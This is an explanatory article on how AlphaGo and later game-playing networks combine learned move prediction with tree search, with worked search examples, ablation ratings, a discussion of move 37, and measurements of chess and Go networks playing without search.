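The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things a person learns.

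AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the time limits of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 of them across many machines.

A second run used a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, with two hours for each side. In a separate tournament at five seconds a move, the ratings were as follows:

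| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |

These results show that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human games, but they are a poor measure of how much human games had limited AlphaGo, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. To measure its effect, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on identical self-play games. Replacing the old layers with residual blocks, in which a group of layers adds its result to its input, added more than 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Much of the margin over AlphaGo Lee could therefore have come from these changes.

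The match with AlphaGo Master is closer to a fair test, since Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. But besides starting from human games, Master also had the older hand-made input features and an extra method of judging positions. DeepMind's comparison of two networks with the same design gives clearer evidence.

### The better predictor was the weaker player

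For this comparison, Silver and colleagues trained the 20-block design of the three-day AlphaGo Zero on the KGS games. They used the same loss, with π set to 100% for the human's move and z set to the result of the human game. They gave the value term a hundredth of its usual weight to keep the network from memorising results. After three days, it predicted 60.4% of moves in KGS games it had not seen, compared with 57.0% for the best version of AlphaGo's first network.

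They then tested this network and the self-play networks on a collection of professional games, which none of them had trained on:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was the best at predicting the professionals' moves. When Silver and colleagues gave it the same search as AlphaGo Zero, it also played better at first, because AlphaGo Zero's self-play began from random moves. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger, although its network was still more than five percentage points less accurate at predicting the professionals' moves.

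The evidence about predicting winners is less clear. Silver and colleagues write in their main text that the human-trained network was also better at this, but it has the largest error in their table. A network that rated every game as even would have an error of 0.25. If the table is right, the self-play network was better at predicting who would win a game between two people, though worse at predicting their moves.

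Among the networks of 2014, better prediction of human moves went with stronger play. Those networks all had the same target, so their accuracy mostly reflected how much each had learned from the games. Here the two networks had the same design and nearly the same loss but different targets, and the one that predicted human moves more accurately was the weaker player. Accuracy at predicting people is therefore not a general measure of how well a network plays.

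Whenever a network learns through self-play to prefer a better move to the one professionals usually play, it becomes worse at predicting professionals. Suppose that in some position 60 out of 100 professionals play A and only one plays B, which wins more often. A network whose first choice is A predicts the professional's move 60% of the time. If it learns through self-play to choose B instead, its accuracy in that position falls to 1%.

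Predicting a professional's move and finding the winning move still overlap a great deal. With about 250 legal moves, a random guess would match the professional's move 0.4% of the time. The three-day self-play network matched it 49% of the time without having seen a human game, presumably because professionals often find the move that wins. The larger network, which trained for longer, agreed with professionals slightly more often, so self-play did not simply take the program further from human play.

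Both programs used search, so the comparison does not show how strong either network's move probabilities are alone. The search also used the networks' estimates of who would win, which may explain some of the difference in strength. Even so, the network that was better at predicting human moves made the weaker program.

The blogger Gavin argues that professional Go players must play suboptimal moves at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person and would choose differently in about half of positions. This assumes that every disagreement is a human mistake. Since Go is a good environment for learning, Gavin expects experts in messier fields to do no better.

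The premise about strength is sound, but the count does not follow from it. Two different moves may be equally good, especially late in a game that one side is already winning. The human-trained network also disagreed with the professionals in 45.7% of positions, and those disagreements can't all be counted as the professionals' mistakes. Gavin acknowledges another problem, which is that the argument treats a game as a set of independent moves. A move chosen as part of a plan can be good for a player who will follow that plan and poor for one who won't.

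In chess, too, playing well is different from predicting people's moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper on the Maia networks, reports that existing chess engines, including an open-source version of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, did not predict human moves well. Maia is a customised AlphaZero that learned from human games instead of self-play. According to a blog summary of the paper, *Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020), Maia predicted between 46% and 52% of human moves, more than the much stronger engines Stockfish and Leela.

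### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero removed the parts of the method specific to Go. It no longer used rotations and reflections of the board, which would make no sense in chess, and it allowed for draws. In chess, it also did without the scoring rules that the strongest programs relied on, which human experts had refined over decades (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). A first match against Stockfish drew complaints about the engine's settings, so DeepMind ran a longer one under tournament conditions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, as VentureBeat reported. The same learning method worked for all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

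AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out which position would follow each move they considered. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero searches without the rules. MuZero turns the board into a set of internal numbers and learns how a move changes them. From these numbers it predicts which move to choose, who will win and any points gained along the way. The numbers don't have to correspond to an actual board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero was still superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record on a standard collection of Atari video games, where the program's only input is the screen.

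## Tree search and move 37

During a match, AlphaGo's networks supplied numbers to a tree search, which explored thousands of continuations before choosing each move. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, dates from 2006, and the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, including Pachi, already used it. "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. The older programs judged a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. DeepMind's new idea, as Dean explains, was to add learned networks to this search.

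### One simulation, step by step

The search builds a tree that starts from the current position. Each branch is a move, and it leads to the position after that move. For every branch the program stores the prior P, the number of visits N and the average value Q of the simulations that passed through it. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0 means an even game. A simulation is one trip down the tree and back, and Silver and colleagues divide it into four steps:

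1. Select. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the tree. It chooses moves for both players this way, each from that player's point of view.
2. Expand. Once simulations have taken the same branch off the edge more than about 40 times, the program adds the new position to the tree. The policy network then gives each legal move there a prior.
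3. Evaluate. The value network estimates who will win from the position at the edge. The program also plays one quick game from there to the end, called a rollout, in which the small, fast move predictor chooses for both sides. The result of the simulation is the average of the two numbers.
4. Back up. The program adds this result to the average of every branch on the path and raises each visit count by one.

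Suppose the value network scores a position at 0.3, but the player loses the rollout. The simulation's result is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. If a move on the path had an average of 0.25 after nine visits, its new average is (9 × 0.25 − 0.35) / 10 = 0.19.

One rollout gives a poor estimate of a position's value, but it takes less time than the policy network needs to pick a single move. The fast predictor picks each move of the rollout in two millionths of a second, while the policy network takes three thousandths of a second.

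When the time for a move runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, since a few lucky simulations could produce a high average. If these are different moves, the match version searches for longer. It also saves the relevant part of the tree for its next turn and keeps searching while the opponent thinks.

### The selection rule

In the first step, the score of a move a in a position s is

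Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where the sum counts the visits to all moves b in that position, and c sets how much the program explores. DeepMind used c = 5 against Fan Hui. The first part of the score is the move's average value so far. The second part is a bonus that grows with the move's prior and shrinks as the program visits the move.

Early in a search the bonus is large, so the program mostly explores moves to which the policy network gives a high probability. Later the averages matter more. While a move goes unvisited, its bonus grows with the square root of the total visits, so in a long enough search the program will try every legal move with a prior above zero.

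A program could instead discard every move below some probability, which Go programmers call hard pruning. In *mini-max with Policy and Value network* (2017), a discussion on a mailing list for Go programmers, Gian-Carlo Pascutto reports that heavy pruning by a policy network seemed to leave "big tactical holes" in his program. Erik van der Werf replies that his program uses predictions only as priors. His program is very selective, but with unlimited simulations it would eventually sample every relevant move.

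### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a position has two moves. Move A has a prior of 99% and a value of 0, which is an even game. Move B has a prior of 1% and a value of 0.6, which is an 80% chance of winning. To keep the arithmetic simple, every simulation returns exactly the move's value, and an unvisited move is given a value of 0.

At first the program visits only A. After 99 visits, A's score is

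0 + 5 × 0.99 × √99 / 100 ≈ 0.493

and B's is

0 + 5 × 0.01 × √99 / 1 ≈ 0.497

so simulation 100 is the first to try B. It returns 0.6, which lifts B's score to 0.85, and the program then visits B another 53 times in a row. By then A's bonus has grown enough to earn it another look, and from there the program alternates between the two, mostly in B's favour:

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B |
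|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 0 |
| 153 | 99 | 54 |
| 260 | about 130 | about 130 |
| 1,000 | about 260 | about 740 |
| 10,000 | about 820 | about 9,180 |

The program plays A, as the policy network suggested, if the search stops before about 260 simulations, and B if it runs longer. The prior delays the choice of B but does not change B's value.

If B's prior is 1 in 10,000 and A has the rest, the program first tries B on simulation 10,000. The wait is shorter when A is doing badly, because an untried move then looks better by comparison. It lasts about 58,000 simulations if A gives a 55% chance of winning, but only about 1,700 if A gives 45%. DeepMind put AlphaGo's speed at roughly 60,000 positions a second, so even the longest of these waits would take about a second.

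Real simulations are noisier than this, and a strong move may look bad until the search finds the right follow-up. If the first visit to B in the original example had returned −0.4, the program would not have tried it again until around simulation 585. A short search can therefore miss a good move that has a low prior and a poor first result.

### Why the priors came from imitation

The example also helps explain why the imitation-trained network supplied better priors than the stronger self-play network, which concentrates on a single best move. A network playing without search loses little by giving the alternatives almost no probability, as long as the move it ranks first is usually good. In a search, the program checks those alternatives next. If self-play had cut B's prior from 1% to 0.01%, the search would have taken a hundred times as long to reach B.

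Silver and colleagues only presume that the variety of human moves made the difference. They report which network worked better in the search, but they report no experiment that separates the variety of its moves from its other qualities. AlphaGo Zero later did very well with priors learned from self-play, but its network learned to match how a search had spread its visits over several moves. This preserves more of the alternatives than rewarding the winner's moves does.

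For judging positions, however, AlphaGo worked better with a value network that predicted the results of games between copies of the self-play network than with one based on the imitation network. It therefore used predictions of human moves to guide its search, and self-play results to help judge the positions it reached.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. With move 36, Lee placed a stone on the fourth line from the right edge. AlphaGo answered with move 37 on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone, which Go players call a shoulder hit. A shoulder hit presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, giving the attacker influence over the centre and the defender territory along the side. Players commonly use it against a stone on the third line, but conventional teaching held that using it against a stone on the fourth line gives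 the defender too much territory.

Commentators almost unanimously said that no human would play the move, according to Dean. A book chapter from Manning recounts that Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional presenting the game in English, took the stone off the demonstration board and looked around as if to check that it was in the right place. "I still don't really understand the mechanics of it," Redmond said the next day. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, and later said the move had changed his mind about whether AlphaGo was creative.

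*AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of the game, tries to explain move 37 by connecting it to two earlier moves at the bottom of the board. At move 15 AlphaGo had threatened to cut between two of Lee's stones, which professionals usually do much later and never without first extending along the bottom. AlphaGo added the extension at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 made the two earlier moves work together, leaving Black with about ten points of territory there. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* adds that the shoulder hit had influence towards the centre and the top. Lee felt obliged to defend the top, and near the end of the game he had to fall back two lines on the right side.

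The move did not win the game by itself. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee played the last quarter with only a minute per move, seemed to stumble for lack of time, and resigned after move 211. AlphaGo's estimates were more favourable to Black. The American Go E-Journal reported that Hassabis said the program was confident from the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

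KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that also learned by self-play, provides better evidence that move 37 was good than the commentators' surprise does. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. Its training resembles that of AlphaGo's successors, so the two programs could share a mistaken preference. Surprising moves can also be bad. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes an early move in game five that looked like a mistake and might or might not have been a creative idea.

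### Where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from

After the match, Google stated that, "based on our data", move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, without identifying a network as the source of the figure. A Google Arts & Culture exhibit on the match attributes the figure to "AlphaGo's calculations", also without specifying a network. Dean attributes it to the imitation-trained policy network.

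Dean's attribution is the natural one, because a network trained to match human moves gives this kind of probability, whereas the network adjusted by self-play no longer estimates what people do. But the 2016 paper does not settle what produced the estimate in March 2016, because it describes AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version of the program that played Lee. Silver and colleagues say only that AlphaGo Lee used a similar approach. DeepMind had improved the policy network, the value network and the search in the five months between the matches. In DeepMind's later tournament, AlphaGo Lee was rated 595 points higher than AlphaGo Fan, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games between them.

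If the figure came from a network like the published one, "a human" means roughly a strong amateur playing online, because the network was trained on such players' games. No one can check a probability of 1 in 10,000 for a single position that had probably never occurred before. The search may also have used a different prior, because the published program adjusted the policy network's probabilities with a temperature first. The figure is best read as showing that the predictor rated the move very unlikely. Google gave the same odds for the move that turned game four in Lee's favor, so people do sometimes find such moves.

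### How the search could arrive at it

Google's statement includes no visit counts or values for move 37, so how the search reached it has to be inferred from the published algorithm. The low prior would have kept the search on more conventional moves at first. As those moves received more visits, the bonus for the shoulder hit would have grown until a simulation tried it. Later simulations would have explored Lee's likely replies and Black's follow-ups. Unless the match version used a different rule to choose its final move, the value network and the rollouts must have rated the resulting positions well enough, on average, for the shoulder hit to receive more visits than any alternative.

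The 2016 paper documents a search of this kind for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui. For each move, it shows the value network's evaluation, the averages from the value network and the rollouts, the policy network's probability and the share of visits. It also gives the most likely line of play according to the search. Fan played a different reply to AlphaGo's move, but in his commentary after the game he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. That prediction came from the search, which had looked for White's best reply as well as Black's best move.

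### The program with parts removed

To find out how much each part contributed, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. Each version had five seconds a move on one machine:

| Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
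| Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Value network | 1,655 |
| Policy network, with no search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts | 1,457 |

All versions used tree search except the one that played directly from the policy network. Three of the versions that searched had no policy network. They still needed priors, which they took from a small predictor that matched patterns of stones, so none of the versions shows how well the search would play without move prediction.

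Removing the policy network from the full program lowered its Elo rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The rollouts therefore contributed more than the value network, although the value network was more novel. Silver and colleagues consider the two complementary because the value network approximates the results of games between strong but slow players, while the rollouts give exact results for games between weak but fast ones. AlphaGo Zero, which had a better network, later did without rollouts.

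The parts played much better together than alone. The policy network without search had a rating of 1,517, and a search with rollouts but no policy network had 1,457. Combined, they reached 2,416, well above Crazy Stone, the best of the other programs, at 1,929. Both the policy network and the rollout predictor had learned only from human games. Adding search with rollouts therefore raised the policy network's rating by about 900 points without any learning from self-play.

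These ratings are only a rough guide to how two versions do against each other. The policy network alone was rated 560 points below the search with the value network and rollouts, so it should have won 4% of their games. It won 48% (margin of error 33% to 65%). It also won 78% of its games against the search that used only rollouts. In those games, playing from good move predictions alone evidently worked as well as searching with poor ones.

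More search also made the same networks stronger. In a separate test at two seconds a move, AlphaGo's rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread to 2,890 with 40. Spreading the search across many machines with a total of 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors raised it to 3,168. The returns diminished as threads were added. Going from one thread to two added 190 points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 89.

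Dean concludes that pattern recognition alone does not lead to superhuman play. This is true of AlphaGo's first policy network, which was rated 1,373 Elo points below the full program. But Dean understates the network's strength by giving it an earlier network's 11% win rate against Pachi. The tournament also tested only one network without search, from 2015, so its results don't establish a limit on how well later networks can play without it.

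### What the label fits

AlphaGo as a whole is a next-move predictor in the output sense, because it produces one move at a time. Its visit counts, divided by their total, also give a probability for each move. The training sense fits the policy network and the rollout predictor, which learned to match human moves, but not the value network, which learned from game results, or the search, whose rules DeepMind wrote by hand. The program as a whole is not a next-move predictor in the mechanism sense, because it compared explicit sequences of future moves before choosing one.

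Move 37 shows the difference between these senses. If Dean is right about the source of the estimate, the part of AlphaGo that predicted human moves gave a human almost no chance of playing the shoulder hit, and the program played it anyway. A program that always played the human move it rated most likely would not have played it.

In *What was so great about Move 37*, the author reports frequently using the move's name as shorthand for AI that finds effective ideas people would not consider, often implying that reinforcement learning has an ingredient that imitation could never replicate. The author admits not knowing the move's details, which do not support such a simple division between reinforcement learning and imitation. Reinforcement learning helped train the value network, but the search also relied on priors and rollouts learned from people. The ratings do not show whether a version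 without the value network would have found the move.

The evidence favours the view that AlphaGo's search was responsible for move 37. But a program may not need to search during the game to find such a move. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to give high probability to the moves its searches preferred, so a network trained that way could learn to suggest a similar shoulder hit without searching.

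## How strong the networks are with search switched off

Nobody has shown that a network can beat the best people at Go or chess by playing straight from its output, with no tree search. The simplest reading of the AlphaGo precedent would require this. Researchers have measured several strong networks without search and put them somewhere between strong master and professional level. Nearly all the strongest ones learned from programs that did search.

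### AlphaGo Zero's network alone

When DeepMind rated the finished AlphaGo Zero, it also entered the program's network in the tournament as a separate player. This player evaluated each position once and played the move with the highest probability. Silver and colleagues give it a rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the same network with search and five seconds a move. The rating formula turns these numbers into expected scores:

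| Opponent | Elo rating | Expected score of AlphaGo Zero's network alone |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | under 0.01% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | under 0.01% |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 2% |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 37% |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | 99.8% |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui 5–0, which searched using 176 graphics processors. It was also far stronger than AlphaGo's first policy network, which was rated 1,517 in the earlier tournament. DeepMind put the two tournaments on the same scale by keeping the old ratings of AlphaGo Fan and three other programs. In 2017, the new network without search exceeded 2,890, the rating that AlphaGo had needed search to reach on a single machine in 2015.

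The network alone is not superhuman by these ratings. Lee Sedol's 4–1 loss to AlphaGo Lee implies a gap of about 240 rating points, which would put Lee near 3,500. The network would then be expected to win about 7% of its games against him. Five games are too few for a precise estimate, and Silver and colleagues report no games between the network alone and a person. They included AlphaGo's results against Fan and Lee when calculating the ratings because ratings based only on games between programs were unrealistically high.

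Search also remained important as the networks improved. Together with a value network and rollouts, it added 1,373 points to the first policy network's rating, and it added 2,130 points to that of AlphaGo Zero's network. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to predict the moves its own searches chose, but it was weaker without search, rating 684 points below AlphaGo Lee.

### An estimate for KataGo

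The Go program KataGo plays straight from its network when its search is limited to one step, or "visit", per move. Its strength in this setting has also been measured. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the network would be rated 2,738 on goratings.org, which rates professional players. The same paper gives 2,979 for Ilya Shikshin, Europe's top-rated professional, who would be expected to score 80% against the network. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) uses the same estimate and gives 3,877 as the highest rating any person had reached on the site by May 2024. A player with that rating should lose to the network about once in 700 games.

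The 2,738 rating is an estimate, not the result of games against professionals, and estimates of this kind can be far off. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives estimates that differ by up to 639 points for a version of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations a move. Working up from the known strength of Pachi at a low setting gave 3,813, close to the best player in the world. Starting from Pachi at a higher setting gave 3,419, and starting from GNU Go gave 3,174, roughly the 300th-best player. But even if KataGo's estimate were 639 points too low, its network would still be 500 points short of the human record.

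The 2022 paper estimates that KataGo is superhuman with a small search of 128 visits a move, far fewer than the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero used in training. The ratings in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* imply about 5,120 for KataGo at 4,096 visits. That is nearly 2,400 points above the network alone, similar to what AlphaGo Zero gained from search.

### A chess network that learned from Stockfish

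The best-known result without search comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the chess engine Stockfish's evaluation of each possible move. "Amortized" means that the computation for planning is done in advance, during training.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took the positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. For every legal move in every position, they let Stockfish search for 50 milliseconds and estimate the player's chance of winning. Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted with a standard formula:

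win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn, or 100 centipawns, becomes a win probability of 59%, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. Labelling all 15.3 billion moves would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

The largest network has 270 million parameters. Its input is a position, written as a string of 77 characters, and one candidate move. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network gives a probability to each bin. The value of move a in position s is then the average

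Q(s, a) = Σ_k z_k · P(z_k | s, a)

where z_k is the win percentage that bin k stands for. If the network gives 70% to a bin at 60 and 30% to a bin at 50, the move's value is 57. The program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest value.

This system is a next-move predictor in that it outputs a move, but it did not learn by matching recorded moves. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that way, to predict Stockfish's preferred move. A small network of 9 million parameters trained to predict the preferred move solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, while one of the same size trained to predict values solved 83.3%. The likely reason is that each position provides only one preferred move to learn from but a value for every legal move. A test with equal amounts of data largely supported this explanation.

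### What the rating of 2,895 means

The large network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in Lichess blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, after the highest title in chess. Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated 2,299.

They suggest three reasons for the difference. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes draw. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. And the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

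The network learned a great deal from its teacher, Stockfish, but was still clearly weaker. In a tournament that included both, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds a move was 412 points ahead, for an expected score of about 91%. With 1.5 seconds for each position, its lead grew to 636 points. The network's rating of 2,895 is higher than the 2,713 that Stockfish had on Lichess at 50 milliseconds a move, but the two are not directly comparable because Stockfish earned its rating against programs.

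The network also had some help from search on Lichess. All moves that lead to a forced checkmate have the same label, 100%, so the network cannot distinguish a win in three moves from a win in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, the researchers checked with Stockfish whenever the network rated its top five moves above 99%. If Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, they played the move it rated highest of the five. This could turn some draws into wins, but it does not explain how the network reached such strong positions.

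Ruoss and colleagues claim grandmaster strength only in games against people. They also warn that opponents who play the network repeatedly might find weaknesses, because it nearly always plays the same move in the same position. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, use "master" instead of "grandmaster" and note that online ratings run well above ratings from games played in person. Apart from blitz on Lichess, the only recorded games between such a network and a person are five exhibition games against a player rated 2100. Nobody has tested one at classical time controls, which give each player hours to think.

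The Lichess rating does not show superhuman play, even taken at face value. Monroe and colleagues put the strongest human players at around 3,000, with some variation between rating systems, and blitz gives people little time to find a machine's mistakes.

### Puzzles and the case against memorisation

The 270-million-parameter network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right. AlphaZero solved 95.6% with a search of 400 simulations a move, and Stockfish solved 99.8% at 50 milliseconds a move. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in the network's training data, so it can't have achieved its score by memorizing the answers.

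The network did less well in full games than on puzzles. AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved almost exactly as many puzzles as the network, but its rating was 171 points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of 73% against the network. Unlike puzzles, most positions in a game don't contain a winning sequence, and a player who handles tactics well can still lose through a series of slightly worse moves.

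An experiment by Miłosz and colleagues shows more clearly that solving puzzles and winning whole games are different skills. They trained a strong chess network further on puzzle solutions, and its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%. The retrained network then played 1,000 games against the original, winning 169 and losing 730. High puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence that a network can play whole games at the level of the best people.

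### Leela's networks and the strictest test

Ruoss and colleagues' program evaluates each legal move separately, though it does not build a search tree. A policy network that evaluates the position once and plays its top-ranked move is a stricter test of move prediction. The strongest measured chess networks of this kind come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that recreates AlphaZero. They learn to match how often Leela's search visits each move, just as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search.

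Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained such a network on 500 million games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. When the network evaluated each position once and played its first choice, its rating was 2,347, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and it used about a thirtieth of the computation. Monroe and colleagues' newer design, Chessformer, reached 2,374 with 191 million parameters. That is 75 points above Ruoss and colleagues' network, which gives Chessformer an expected score of about 61% against it, although each of the two ratings has a margin of error of around 36 points.

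Much of Chessformer's improvement came from how it represents the board. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer treats the position as a line of text, so two diagonally opposite corners are as far apart as possible, even though a bishop can travel between them in one move. Chessformer learns which squares are relevant to each other in a given position. Ruoss and colleagues gained 234 points by going from 9 million to 136 million parameters, but only 40 more by going to 270 million. Chessformer did better with fewer parameters, so the limit their network reached was partly due to its design.

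If a network also estimates who will win, the program can use those estimates to choose moves. It tries each legal move, uses the network to evaluate the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This method raised Chessformer's rating to 2,466. Researchers count it as playing without search, but Monroe and Chalmers describe it as imitating a search one move deep. It does compare the positions that different moves lead to, so 2,374 is a better measure of a next-move predictor.

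All these ratings come from games between programs, on a scale that fixes the network of Ruoss and colleagues at 2,299. Chessformer's strength against people without search is unknown. Adding its 75-point lead to the 2,895 that the older network earned against people would not give a reliable estimate. The older network's two ratings are 596 points apart, which shows how badly scores against programs can predict scores against people.

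Leela is far stronger with search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network was rated 2,292 when it played its top-ranked move without search and 2,858 with 400 simulations a move. Replacing another older network with Chessformer raised the rating of the full program, which includes search, by more than 100 points, and the program then beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

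In some positions, a network alone evaluates the position more accurately than a long search. In one computer championship game, Leela saved a lost position against Stockfish by building a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still gave the stronger side an advantage worth seven pawns. Monroe and Chalmers' network, in a single evaluation, gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. This shows that a network that has learned from many searches can recognise something that one very large search misses. Monroe and Chalmers chose the position because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

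### Training a network to play without search

Leela's networks are trained to help a search and, as with AlphaGo's two policy networks, the best network for a search is not necessarily the best one for playing alone. A network playing alone also makes mistakes that a searching program would avoid, so it reaches positions that are rare in its training games. The published ratings might therefore underestimate how well a network could play without search if it were trained to do so.

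Miłosz and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with BT4, a network released by the Leela project. BT4 matches Chessformer's published dimensions and puzzle score, so they assume it has the same rating, 2,374. Lin, Jin and colleagues studied the computation inside BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), and they call the network grandmaster-level, which is a stronger label than that rating suggests.

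Miłosz and colleagues let BT4 play against itself without search for 2,000 training steps and adjusted it according to its estimates of who was winning and the results of the games. A penalty discouraged it from dropping moves the original network had rated as promising. Their highest-rated version gained 16.6 rating points, with a margin of error of 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52%. Since this was the best of many versions, the small gain may be partly luck.

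The puzzles show why the gain was small. In 71% of the positions where BT4 chose a wrong move, the right move was its second choice. Training corrected 29% of these, but none of the 186 positions where the right move ranked sixth or lower. It also corrected none of the 390 positions where the original network gave the right move a probability below 5%. In this kind of training, the network learns only from moves it tries, and it rarely tries a move to which it gives a very low probability, whereas a long enough tree search would reach it.

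Two thousand steps are very few compared with BT4's original training, so this result does not establish an upper limit on strength without search. It does suggest that brief further training on a corrected target would not add hundreds of points.

### The measurements side by side

Ratings in this table are comparable only between rows with the same comparison group.

| System | Trained on | Search at play time | Strength | Compared with |
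|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's first policy network | Human moves | None | 1,517 | Go programs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network | Choices of its own search | None | 3,055 | Go programs, with two human matches to anchor the scale |
| AlphaGo Zero | Choices of its own search | Five seconds a move | 5,185 | Go programs, with two human matches to anchor the scale |
| KataGo's network | Self-play with search | None | About 2,738 (estimate) | Go professionals, indirectly |
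| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish's value for each move | None, except Stockfish's help in some won positions | 2,895 | People in Lichess blitz |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish's value for each move | None, except Stockfish's help in some won positions | 2,299 | Chess programs |
| Chessformer, first choice | Choices of Leela's search | None | 2,374 | Chess programs |
| Chessformer, best resulting position | Results of Leela's games | One move ahead | 2,466 | Chess programs |
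| BT4 after extra self-play | Choices of Leela's search, then games without search | None | About 2,391 | Chess programs |

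## What a move-predicting network computes in one pass

Ratings measure how well a network plays without search, but not how it chooses its moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. A network may play the fork because it has worked out that the knight will capture one of them next turn, or because forks have a recognisable shape and usually turn out well. The move is the same either way, but only the second explanation fits the mechanism sense of "next-move predictor". Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which explanation is correct.

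### Reading activations and changing them

As a network processes a position, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations and passes them to the next. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read one fact from these numbers, such as whether a king is in check, while leaving the network itself unchanged. The usual form is

g(z) = w · z + b

where z stands for the activations of one layer. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until g(z) matches the fact as closely as possible. If the probe then gives right answers for new positions, that layer contains the fact in an easily readable form. The formula has to be simple, because a powerful probe could work out the fact for itself. As a further check, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and compare the two.

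A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) adds that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the fact it is meant to detect. For instance, a probe for an unsafe king might only detect how many enemy pieces are nearby.

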